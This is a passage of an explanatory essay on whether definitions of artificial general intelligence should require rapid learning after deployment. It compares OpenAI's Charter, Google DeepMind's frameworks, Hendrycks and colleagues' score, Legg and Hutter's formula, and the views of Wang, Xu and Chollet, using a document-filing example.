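# Should a definition of artificial general intelligence require rapid learning after deployment?

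## What learning after deployment means, and why AGI definitions differ over it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for a machine with something like the full range of human intellectual ability, unlike a program that can only play chess. Researchers have never agreed on a much more precise definition. In September 2026, two prominent people in the industry said that AGI had arrived.

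OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI for them, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). That weekend Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's launch materials, however, make no formal claim to AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

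A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It said neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. No empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

Press coverage supplied the missing definitions. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* gives two. The first describes a system able to "learn, reason and apply knowledge" across many domains at a human level. The second, from OpenAI's Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't mention learning. OpenAI's is a broad-skill definition, based on the range and level of tasks a system can perform, however it came to perform them. A learning-based definition is instead based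 on how well or how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

The learning at issue can be mundane. For example, a new employee might join a firm that files contracts by expiry year and leases by the building's street, which hardly any other firm does. The employee files two contracts by signing date and then puts a lease in the wrong drawer, and a colleague corrects each mistake. After these three corrections, the employee files new documents correctly, and still does so the following week.

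### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Astra is a language model, a program that produces text and, with suitable software, actions on a computer by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* describes as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge.

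Training sets those numbers. The developers give the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the word that actually came next probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. For each weight, the training program works out whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. To predict words well, a model has to absorb a good deal about the world as well as grammar, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Developers usually follow this with further training in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success.

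Deployment is the point at which people start using a trained system, which then encounters information that its developers did not have in training. Developers usually freeze the weights before release. After that, according to Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, nothing the model encounters becomes part of it, including documents that users give it and preferences they ask it to remember. Astra's training knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, four months before its release (the date comes from ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, a launch report in Hebrew). That knowledge cannot include a filing rule that a firm adopted in June 2026, or an older one that the firm never wrote down in public.

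Astra could still do the new employee's job by using its context window, which holds the text the model can take into account as it writes: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents supplied, and the results of searches and other tools. Astra's window holds about 1.05 million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to ynet, which is more than enough for *War and Peace*. If a colleague corrects the model three times, the corrections stay in the window as text, and the model may well file the fourth document correctly because of them. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which material in the current input changes the model's behaviour but not its weights.

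On Monday the colleague opens a new session. The model's weights haven't changed, and its context window no longer contains the corrections. It will go back to filing by signing date unless the corrections were saved outside the model.

That something is usually the harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. A harness can save a line such as "contracts by expiry year, leases by street" to a file on Friday and load it into the model's context window on Monday. The choice of harness can matter a lot. On one test of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another that let it keep its reasoning from move to move, according to Business Standard.

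The alternative is to let the weights keep changing. Continual learning means learning new things one after another without losing what was learned before. A column in Mint describes a law firm whose model would adjust its weights to reflect every correction a partner makes to an associate's draft. It also mentions a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training notes and updates its weights with them. The column guesses that only safety worries keep AI companies from shipping such models. That probably overestimates the technology, since training a network on new material tends to damage what it could do before, a problem that continual learning researchers are still trying to solve.

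### Plasticity, sample efficiency and retention

People who say that AGI must be able to "learn" can mean several things, which the filing example helps to distinguish. Let *a*(*n*, *t*) be the share of new documents that the employee files correctly *t* days after receiving *n* corrections. The documents have to be new because putting the same three back where the colleague moved them would only show that the employee remembers three answers.

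Plasticity is the capacity to acquire or revise a competence when existing behaviour is inadequate. In the notation, an employee shows plasticity if some number of corrections raises *a*(*n*, 0) clearly above its starting value, *a*(0, 0). The condition about inadequate behaviour matters when designing a test, because an employee who comes from another firm with the same rules will make no mistakes on the first day, and an observer will learn nothing about that person's plasticity.

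Sample efficiency is how few examples, trials or hours of experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. If the level is 95% of documents correct, sample efficiency depends on the smallest *n* for which *a*(*n*, 0) reaches 0.95. That number depends on the level chosen and on what the learner already knows, since someone who has worked in an archive will need fewer corrections than someone who hasn't. "Three corrections" is therefore not a measure of the learner's ability to learn alone, and differences in prior knowledge also make it awkward to compare a person with a machine that has read much of the internet.

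Retention is whether a system can still use what it learned after the session ends. Here, that means comparing *a*(3, 0) with *a*(3, 7), the results immediately after three corrections and a week later.

One colleague might need three hundred corrections to stop making a mistake but never make it again, while another might need only three but forget them all by Monday. Both are plastic, but calling either one simply "able to learn" or "unable to learn" leaves out how quickly they learn and how long they remember.

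Much of the argument about Astra ignores these distinctions. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* describes an AGI as able to pick up a new skill without anyone retraining or reprogramming it. This definition requires plasticity, but it doesn't limit how slowly the system may learn or say whether it must still have the skill a week later. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet; it would have read far less than people have and learn much better. His objection is about sample efficiency, and mostly about training, which happens before deployment. A company could meet it by training a model on a small library, even if the deployed model lost every correction by the next day.

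In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Ben Thompson granted that a language model has already learned, and asked whether AGI needs one that learns continuously or whether writing things down is enough. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes is a detail. For him, the real question is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs.

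Brockman has a point about the employee, since nobody would say that someone who keeps the rules on a card in the desk has failed to learn them. But the card works because the employee can tell when to consult it and can handle a document it doesn't cover. Rules are also much easier to fit on a card than a feel for which clients will complain. Notes can also hurt performance. OpenAI had spent much of the year writing instructions to show its models how to do things properly inside the company, and Brockman said in the same interview that a number of them now make Astra perform worse.

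### Why the definitions came to differ

The disagreement over definitions goes back to the origins of the term "AGI". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. It had no skills besides chess and no way to learn others. People who focus on its missing skills will define AGI by breadth of skill, while those who focus on its inability to learn will arrive at a learning-based definition.

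When people were the only example of general intelligence, it hardly mattered whether a definition required broad skills or the ability to acquire new ones. A person who can draft a contract, cook and read a map must have learned to do so and can normally still learn, so the range of someone's skills was good evidence that they could acquire more. That inference is weaker for language models, because nearly all of their learning takes place in training, and then the developers freeze the weights. At least in principle, a system can now have broad skills without continuing to learn, and a definition written with people in mind may not settle whether that system counts as AGI.

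It is also easy to confuse the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig declared that AGI had already arrived, arguing that the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. But handling an unfamiliar request is a weaker ability than learning. A model might make a sensible first guess about where to file a lease, then repeat it however many times someone corrects it.

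### The question, and what a definition is for

The question is whether the definition of "AGI" should include the ability to learn quickly from little evidence after deployment. Such learning is plainly useful, and an employer would pay for it, but that doesn't make it part of the definition, since employers also pay for punctuality. Whether current systems can learn this way is a separate question for experiments, and the answer may change with the next release. Someone could be sure that Astra would master the filing rules in three corrections yet think this irrelevant to whether it is AGI, or think such learning essential and be quite unsure how Astra would do.

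Experiment alone cannot settle what a word should mean, but some meanings serve a given purpose better than others. Formosa Deportiva reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "at best" a "very poorly defined term" days before the Astra launch. People still use the term to make decisions, though, and they need different things from it.

A forecast about AGI needs a definition that lets people who disagree about AI look at public evidence on a set date and reach the same verdict. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry's claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and treated success at eight as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus pointed to those criteria in answering Huang, according to the AGI Society. Such a list is comparatively easy to score. A learning requirement is harder to score because someone must find a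 task the system has not encountered, give it a fixed amount of instruction and test it a week later. A forecaster might leave the requirement out for that reason alone, even while believing that learning is central to AGI.

When a lot of money depends on a contract's trigger, an arbitrator must be able to establish whether it has been met. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to contain a trigger tied to AGI. At the Astra launch, Brockman told reporters that the term "AGI" no longer had that role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). If the parties care about the value of the work done, learning may matter to them only indirectly. For example, a firm that buys a filing service wants its leases filed correctly, and will care how the system learns mainly if the rules change more often than the supplier updates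 the product.

Developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will stay the same afterwards, and regulators use the computing power spent on training as a rough guide to what it can do. Mint argues that both practices fail for a model whose weights keep changing, since the test describes the model only as it was when tested. This gives regulators a strong reason to watch for learning after deployment, but a weaker reason to include it in the definition of AGI, because a rule that applied only to AGI would then exempt a dangerous system that does not learn after deployment. OpenAI's top cybersecurity threshold depends on neither AGI nor learning after deployment. Astra crossed it because it could find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on them, according to Business Standard. Where a law does use the term AGI, the wording of the definition determines which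 systems the law covers, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions in circulation.

Scientists classifying systems need a quick verdict less than forecasters or arbitrators do, and have more reason to care how a system came by its performance. Mitchell, also in Scientific American, objects to giving machines the bar exam and similar tests because a good score doesn't show whether a system is repeating its training data or can learn flexibly. Suppose one employee arrived knowing the filing rules and another worked them out from three corrections. Both would have the same record at the end of the month. A researcher who wants to predict how each would do at a different firm has a reason to put them in different classes, even if telling them apart takes an experiment that no forecaster or arbitrator would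 want to pay for.

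## Definitions that ask for a broad range of skills

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the employee who arrives knowing the filing rules and the one who learns them from three corrections would belong in the same class, because they do the same valuable work. Other broad-skill definitions do mention learning, and a few make it a component with its own tests, so it matters which definition a forecast or contract uses.

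### Where learning goes unmentioned

OpenAI's Charter does not explicitly require an AGI to learn after deployment. It does require an AGI to be "highly autonomous", but whether that involves learning depends on how much the system's work changes. A system is hardly autonomous if its supplier has to rewrite its instructions whenever a firm changes its filing rules. In a firm whose rules stay the same, a well-prepared model could work alone for a long time without learning, as a thermostat does.

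The phrase "economically valuable work" might also require learning, but only as far as the work demands it. People learn a lot on the job, so a system that had to outperform a clerk over a whole year of employment would need to learn too, or have some substitute for learning. However, the Charter doesn't specify whether to count work by task, by occupation or by wages. Because it asks only for "most" work, a system could also fail at every job that depends on learning and still meet the definition, provided those jobs make up less than half of the total.

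This affects OpenAI's promise, in the same document, to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival whose system had very broad skills but couldn't learn a new filing rule might already be close to AGI under the Charter's wording but far from it under a definition that requires learning.

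The definition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly added a financial requirement but still did not require learning. According to The Decoder, which relays a report by The Information, the system also had to be capable of generating returns of around $100 billion for early investors. OpenAI has since moved its emphasis away from AGI. In April 2026, Sam Altman published new principles that deal more with the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

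### Learning as part of generality

The best-known attempt to organize AGI definitions comes from Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually called the "Levels of AGI" paper, reviews nine earlier definitions and replaces the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

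| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
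| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

The examples are from the paper and now historical. The requirement for the right-hand column matters more here. A system must be able to do a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Metacognitive abilities are those a system uses to monitor and manage its own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues call them key prerequisites for generality because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use that people will find for it.

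The scoring rule in Morris and colleagues' definition is looser than its apparent requirement to learn new skills. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks, and the paper explicitly leaves open whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, are compulsory. Morris and colleagues expect the eventual pass mark to be very high but probably short of 100%, partly because individual people's abilities are uneven too. A system that fails to learn a new skill could keep its level if that is one task among several hundred, but it wouldn't count as general if the task is compulsory. Morris and colleagues didn't have to choose between these rules because they proposed no benchmark.

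Morris and colleagues' treatment of the models of 2023 points towards the lenient reading. They class ChatGPT and its competitors as general AI at level 1, even though developers had frozen those models' weights. The weaknesses they mention are in mathematics and factual accuracy. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had counted learning from a few examples in the prompt as a sign of generality. In response, Morris and colleagues put "learn" in quotation marks, but their objection is that the models weren't reliable enough. In-context learning therefore seems to have been enough for level 1. They may have wanted more at level 2 and above, where models are compared with skilled adults, but they don't say so.

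Two of the paper's principles are compatible with requiring learning after deployment, although they might seem to exclude it. Under "potential, not deployment", a system can qualify as AGI without being put on the market. An examiner can still test its learning in a laboratory by inventing a filing rule that the developers have never seen and teaching it to the system. The other principle, "capabilities, not processes", means that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works internally. Learning a skill counts as a capability if the test is whether the system can do the new task afterwards, but the principle rules out requiring that the learning take place in the weights.

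The grid sets no standard for how fast a system must learn or how long it must remember. The percentile scale could supply one if an examiner counted how many corrections people and the system each need, but the paper doesn't discuss this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, also reads the general column as including learning new skills. It reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the grid has only two degrees of generality, "narrow" and "general". They propose five degrees, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. This would measure breadth more finely, but a system that needs three corrections could still be assigned the same degree as one that needs three hundred.

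Morris and colleagues also place OpenAI's definition at level 4 in the general column of their grid. They like that the Charter doesn't specify how a system must work, but object that its definition may miss abilities with no clear market price, such as artistic creativity. They don't point out that the general column includes learning, which the Charter doesn't mention.

### Learning as part of a score

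The most detailed broad-skill definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), which counts an AI as an AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. Hendrycks and colleagues score AIs against that standard from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. They leave out economic value because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions.

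"A Definition of AGI" uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities, to decide what belongs in its score. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method in which researchers give many people many different tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember word lists well, but aren't especially good at rotating shapes in their heads, that is evidence for a memory ability separate from a spatial one. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrow ones. Designers of most major individually administered intelligence tests now draw on it. The paper's co-authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, who has written much of the recent literature on the theory.

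Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities from the theory and give each a weight of 10%. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
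| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Learning after deployment falls mainly under long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information from recent experience. Its ten points are divided among three parts. Associative memory, worth four points, is the ability to link previously unconnected things. In one sample item, the system must recall the name of a person it met yesterday, and in another it must format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Meaningful memory, worth three, covers the gist of events and stories, such as the ending of a user's draft novel from the day before. Verbatim memory, also worth three, covers exact recall of details such as an address the user mentioned earlier.

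The filing rules would fit almost perfectly into the associative part, which includes what the paper calls personalization adherence. This means tying rules or corrections to a particular setting and applying them there without a reminder. In the notation of the filing example, these items concern *a*(*n*, *t*) when *t* is hours or days. They set no explicit limit on *n*, the number of corrections, though a question about someone the system met yesterday suggests a single exposure. Most of the other sample items involve recalling facts and events, which is quite different from acquiring a skill.

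Induction, one of two smaller tests under on-the-spot reasoning, is worth 4% and uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid of figures and picks the missing one. The researchers keep two private sets of these puzzles and present them both as pictures and in words. For each form, a system gets no points if it scores below the 50th percentile of people, one point if it scores between the 50th and the 90th, and two from the 90th upwards. GPT-5 got two of the four points. The test is closer to reasoning than to learning on the job, because although the system must find an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence, it gets no feedback and needn't use the rule again.

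Adaptation, worth 1%, is a better match for plasticity. It uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number while the examiner says only "right" or "wrong". At some point the examiner changes the rule without warning, and the test-taker has to notice the change and find the new rule. To earn the point, a system must make fewer than 15 errors in all. Nobody can discover a hidden rule without making some mistakes, so this limit is a crude measure of sample efficiency. GPT-5 scored zero. The test takes place in one sitting, so it doesn't measure retention.

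Strictly speaking, this definition requires learning, because AGI means a score of 100% and a system that stores nothing can't reach that. A threshold of 90% or lower would remove the requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and they compare its condition to amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores for this reason. A forecaster who asks about "an AGI score of at least 90%" would be asking a quite different question from the one in the paper.

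GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. The largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and there was no gain in memory storage. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, but in August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The framework is a list of tasks that people grade by hand, with published datasets to help on some of them. Anyone can therefore score a newer model, but two careful graders may well disagree. When the paper came out, its authors thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year.

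A researcher's blog post, *Continual Learning*, takes the zero on memory storage to show that continual learning is missing, and argues that until someone develops it, nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss continual learning here, and argue that long contexts and document search only hide the gap. But their sample items are easier than full continual learning. None of them would reveal, for example, that an assistant that remembered Friday's balance-sheet standard on Monday had become worse at arithmetic in the meantime.

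### Learning as a faculty of its own

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists learning as one of ten faculties, whereas the laboratory's earlier framework gave it as an example in a column heading. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

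They define learning as acquiring new knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction. In their view, an AGI should be able to form concepts, link events that occur together, and learn from reward and punishment, from watching others, and from practice. It should also be able to learn new languages, including programming languages. A clerk who files a lease wrongly and is corrected learns from consequences, while one who watches a colleague file it learns by observation. A system might be able to learn by observation but be very bad at learning from consequences.

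Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a faculty separate from learning, a distinction close to the one between plasticity and retention. A system has a learning failure if it can recall what it already knew but can't update it, and a memory failure if it takes in something new and later loses it. They say in a footnote that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and that robust, adaptive behaviour requires learning and retaining new things over time. This is the clearest statement in any of these broad-skill frameworks that a session-only learner, which adapts within one session and keeps nothing afterwards, falls short.

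Under the framework, examiners would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to a system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. They would then calculate the percentage of adults the system beats on each of the ten faculties, without adding the results into one number. Equal conditions could make sample efficiency part of the test without anyone having to define it, because if the adults get three examples of a new rule, the system also gets three.

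Burnell and colleagues don't name a pass mark for AGI, but they say that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. So strength in mathematics can't make up for weakness in learning, as it could if the scores were added together. Anyone using the framework to settle a forecast would still have to choose a percentile. The possibilities discussed in the paper include beating the median adult on all ten faculties and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

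Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and outsiders can't easily separate them. A system's measured intelligence then depends partly on its harness. They accept this, and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A model whose harness saved the filing rules on Friday could therefore get credit for remembering them on Monday. They also note that tools can spoil some tests. For example, a question about a historical date doesn't test a system's memory if the system looks up the answer on the internet.

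### Tests made for people

The last two frameworks both draw on the study of human minds, but a test that measures learning in a person may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. Morris and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, writing that researchers should check whether tests from psychology suit computers before using them as AGI benchmarks.

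Factor analysis makes the problem worse for Hendrycks and colleagues because it describes how test scores vary together among people. People who do well on matrix puzzles tend to do well on many other tests, so psychologists can learn a lot from these puzzles. The puzzles might be much less informative about a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the correlation may not hold for AI systems. In response, they give reasoning the same 10% weight as everything else and treat the matrices only as a direct measure of abstract induction.

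This is a reasonable answer to how much each ability should count, but it doesn't show that a model which solves the matrices has the ability people use to solve them. The choice of abilities is also open to question, because the list of ten came from the same human correlations that the authors decline to use for the weights. They cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training, so machine scores are related to some degree. But the score for memory storage stayed at zero while the total more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the ten abilities being correlated in machines as they are in people.

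Tests of learning are especially vulnerable to prior knowledge. Most people who take the card-sorting test have never heard of it. A language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of it, so the model may have learned both the likely rules and the fact that they will change. It could then stay under 15 errors with very little ability to adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They award the point for card sorting only subject to checks for memorization, and they recommend altering test questions slightly to see whether performance holds up. But changing the pictures on the cards would be a weak check, because the model could still use what it had learned about the rule switching.

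A test can also be too easy for a machine for reasons unrelated to training data. Asking a person to repeat an address after a few hours tests how well that person stored it, but a computer program can save the address in a text file and return it perfectly next year. Burnell and colleagues would accept this as memory, since they care how well a system keeps track of information, not how it does so. That is consistent, but a high score on exact recall is then weaker evidence that a machine can learn the filing rules than that a person can.

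The Google DeepMind researchers call for stricter precautions than Hendrycks and colleagues do: private test items, several formats for each faculty and an independent audit. They also concede that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that researchers have yet to establish how a weakness in any one faculty affects real-world performance. They found large gaps in the existing tests for several areas, including learning. Google DeepMind announced the framework together with a public competition to build new tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

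## Definitions that ask for the ability to learn

Under a learning-based definition, a system's existing skills are only evidence of its ability to learn, and sometimes poor evidence. Researchers who define intelligence this way disagree about what to measure. Some require only that a system adapt, while others would measure how much experience it needed to adapt.

### Doing well in unknown environments

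The most abstract account comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later worked on both of Google DeepMind's frameworks, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter reviewed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and found that these often mentioned learning, adaptation or experience. They inferred that intelligence is for dealing with situations that nobody could have fully anticipated. In their summary, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts.

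To make this precise, they have the agent and its environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody explains the goal to the agent. It has to work that out from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. The agent's intelligence is then:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

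- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
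- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.

To score well, an agent must learn, because it starts without knowing which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and a player can do no better than guess "one" every round. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%. A player who can't change the guess will do badly with one pair of coins or the other, and the sum includes both games. For the same reason, the chess machine Deep Blue scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

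Legg and Hutter also argued that intelligence must lie in learning as fast as the problem allows, because solving a hard problem immediately shows experience, while solving it eventually may take only blind trial and error. The usual way to favour speed is to shrink rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay. They rejected this because any constant factor also limits how far ahead an agent benefits from planning. A factor of 0.95, for example, limits it to about 20 steps. Instead, they capped the total reward at 1 and let the timing of rewards vary by environment.

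How much reward an agent loses by learning slowly therefore depends on the environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−*k*) at step *k* if it has just switched between two actions, "up" and "down". An agent that alternates from the start receives about 0.25 in total, while one that receives nothing before step 11 ends up with about 0.001. Another environment might give no reward until step 1,000, in which case an agent that needs 500 trials to learn would do as well as one that needs five. Their measure does test how quickly an agent learns from data, as Legg and Hutter say, but only through the rewards that a slow learner misses, because the formula has no term for the amount of experience.

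The formula also doesn't require learning to change the agent itself. The rule *π* can stay the same forever because its input is the entire history. A language model with frozen weights meets this description as long as the history fits in its context window, and in-context learning could raise its score. Legg and Hutter would even count a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent, however inefficient it was, if it worked well in enough environments.

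The main practical difficulty is that no program can calculate *K* for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say that the measure is hard to turn into a practical test because it is "only asymptotically computable". Legg and Hutter had defended the definition against this complaint by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity and keep looking for better tests, although nobody can check for every regularity. This is a good defence of a theoretical definition, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a forecast came true.

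The weights are also disputed. Program length depends partly on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but concede that they have no elegant solution. They justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. If these criticisms are right, the formula still describes an agent that learns, but its ranking of agents is much less credible.

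### Adapting with too little knowledge

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that already knows the filing rules and has all the time and memory it needs has no opportunity to show intelligence in this sense.

Legg and Hutter quote Wang's definition and object to its condition that resources be scarce. They argue that the condition is superfluous if scarcity is unavoidable in the physical world, and wrong if it isn't, since having resources to spare would not make an immensely powerful computer unintelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

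In *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), Bowen Xu, also at Temple, sides with Wang but sets a weaker condition, requiring only that resources be limited. Ordinary machine learning therefore counts as a kind of intelligence, since a network in training adapts with a finite computer, even if that computer is big enough for the job. Xu argues that the limit is worth mentioning because ignoring it leads researchers to overlook forgetting. A system with finite memory that keeps encountering new things must eventually discard some of what it has learned, and it can do this well or badly.

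Xu defines general intelligence as adaptation to an *open* environment, one that can change fundamentally and whose problems are not fixed in advance. Limited resources become insufficient in such an environment, so he regards his definition as almost equivalent to Wang's. He defines an AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment and satisfies some additional principles. He deliberately leaves these principles unspecified because researchers disagree about whether they should include reasoning, planning, emotion or nothing at all.

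Xu calls intelligence a meta-capability, meaning an ability to acquire abilities. He notes that AI researchers often solve a problem that seemed to require intelligence, then look at the solution and doubt that the machine was intelligent. Xu thinks these doubts are often justified because the developers had solved the problem and the machine only carried out their solution. In his view, a calculator is not intelligent at all, while a microbe may be if it can learn. He adds that a system able to solve many problems may be unable to learn, since programmers could have told it how to solve each one.

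Xu's definition of adaptation has two parts. A system's performance must tend to improve while its environment is fairly stable, and its internal state must change in a consistent direction. On this basis, Xu says that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence in training but none when people test them afterwards. However, a model with frozen weights might still meet the definition. If it files the fourth lease correctly after three corrections, its performance has improved. Whether it also meets the second condition depends on whether the text in its context window counts as part of its internal state.

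Xu's argument is weakest in its premise, "if a system is intelligent, it can learn", which Xu adopts as an axiom and considers too intuitive to need much argument. For someone unsure whether AGI must be able to learn, the axiom assumes the answer. It also implies that a microbe that learns one simple association is more intelligent than a system that can draft contracts and prove theorems but can no longer learn. Xu can reply that drafting and proving are skills, the products of someone's intelligence. That reply is consistent, but it gives people who use "intelligent" for the skills themselves no reason to stop.

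### Chollet's price on prior knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, gives a fuller argument against judging intelligence by skill. He says developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data. His example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

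Chollet accepts skill as good evidence of intelligence in people, since they have to learn a skill such as chess, but not in a machine whose developers could have supplied the skill another way. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalize. He intends the definition to help researchers build more flexible systems and doesn't claim that it is the only true one.

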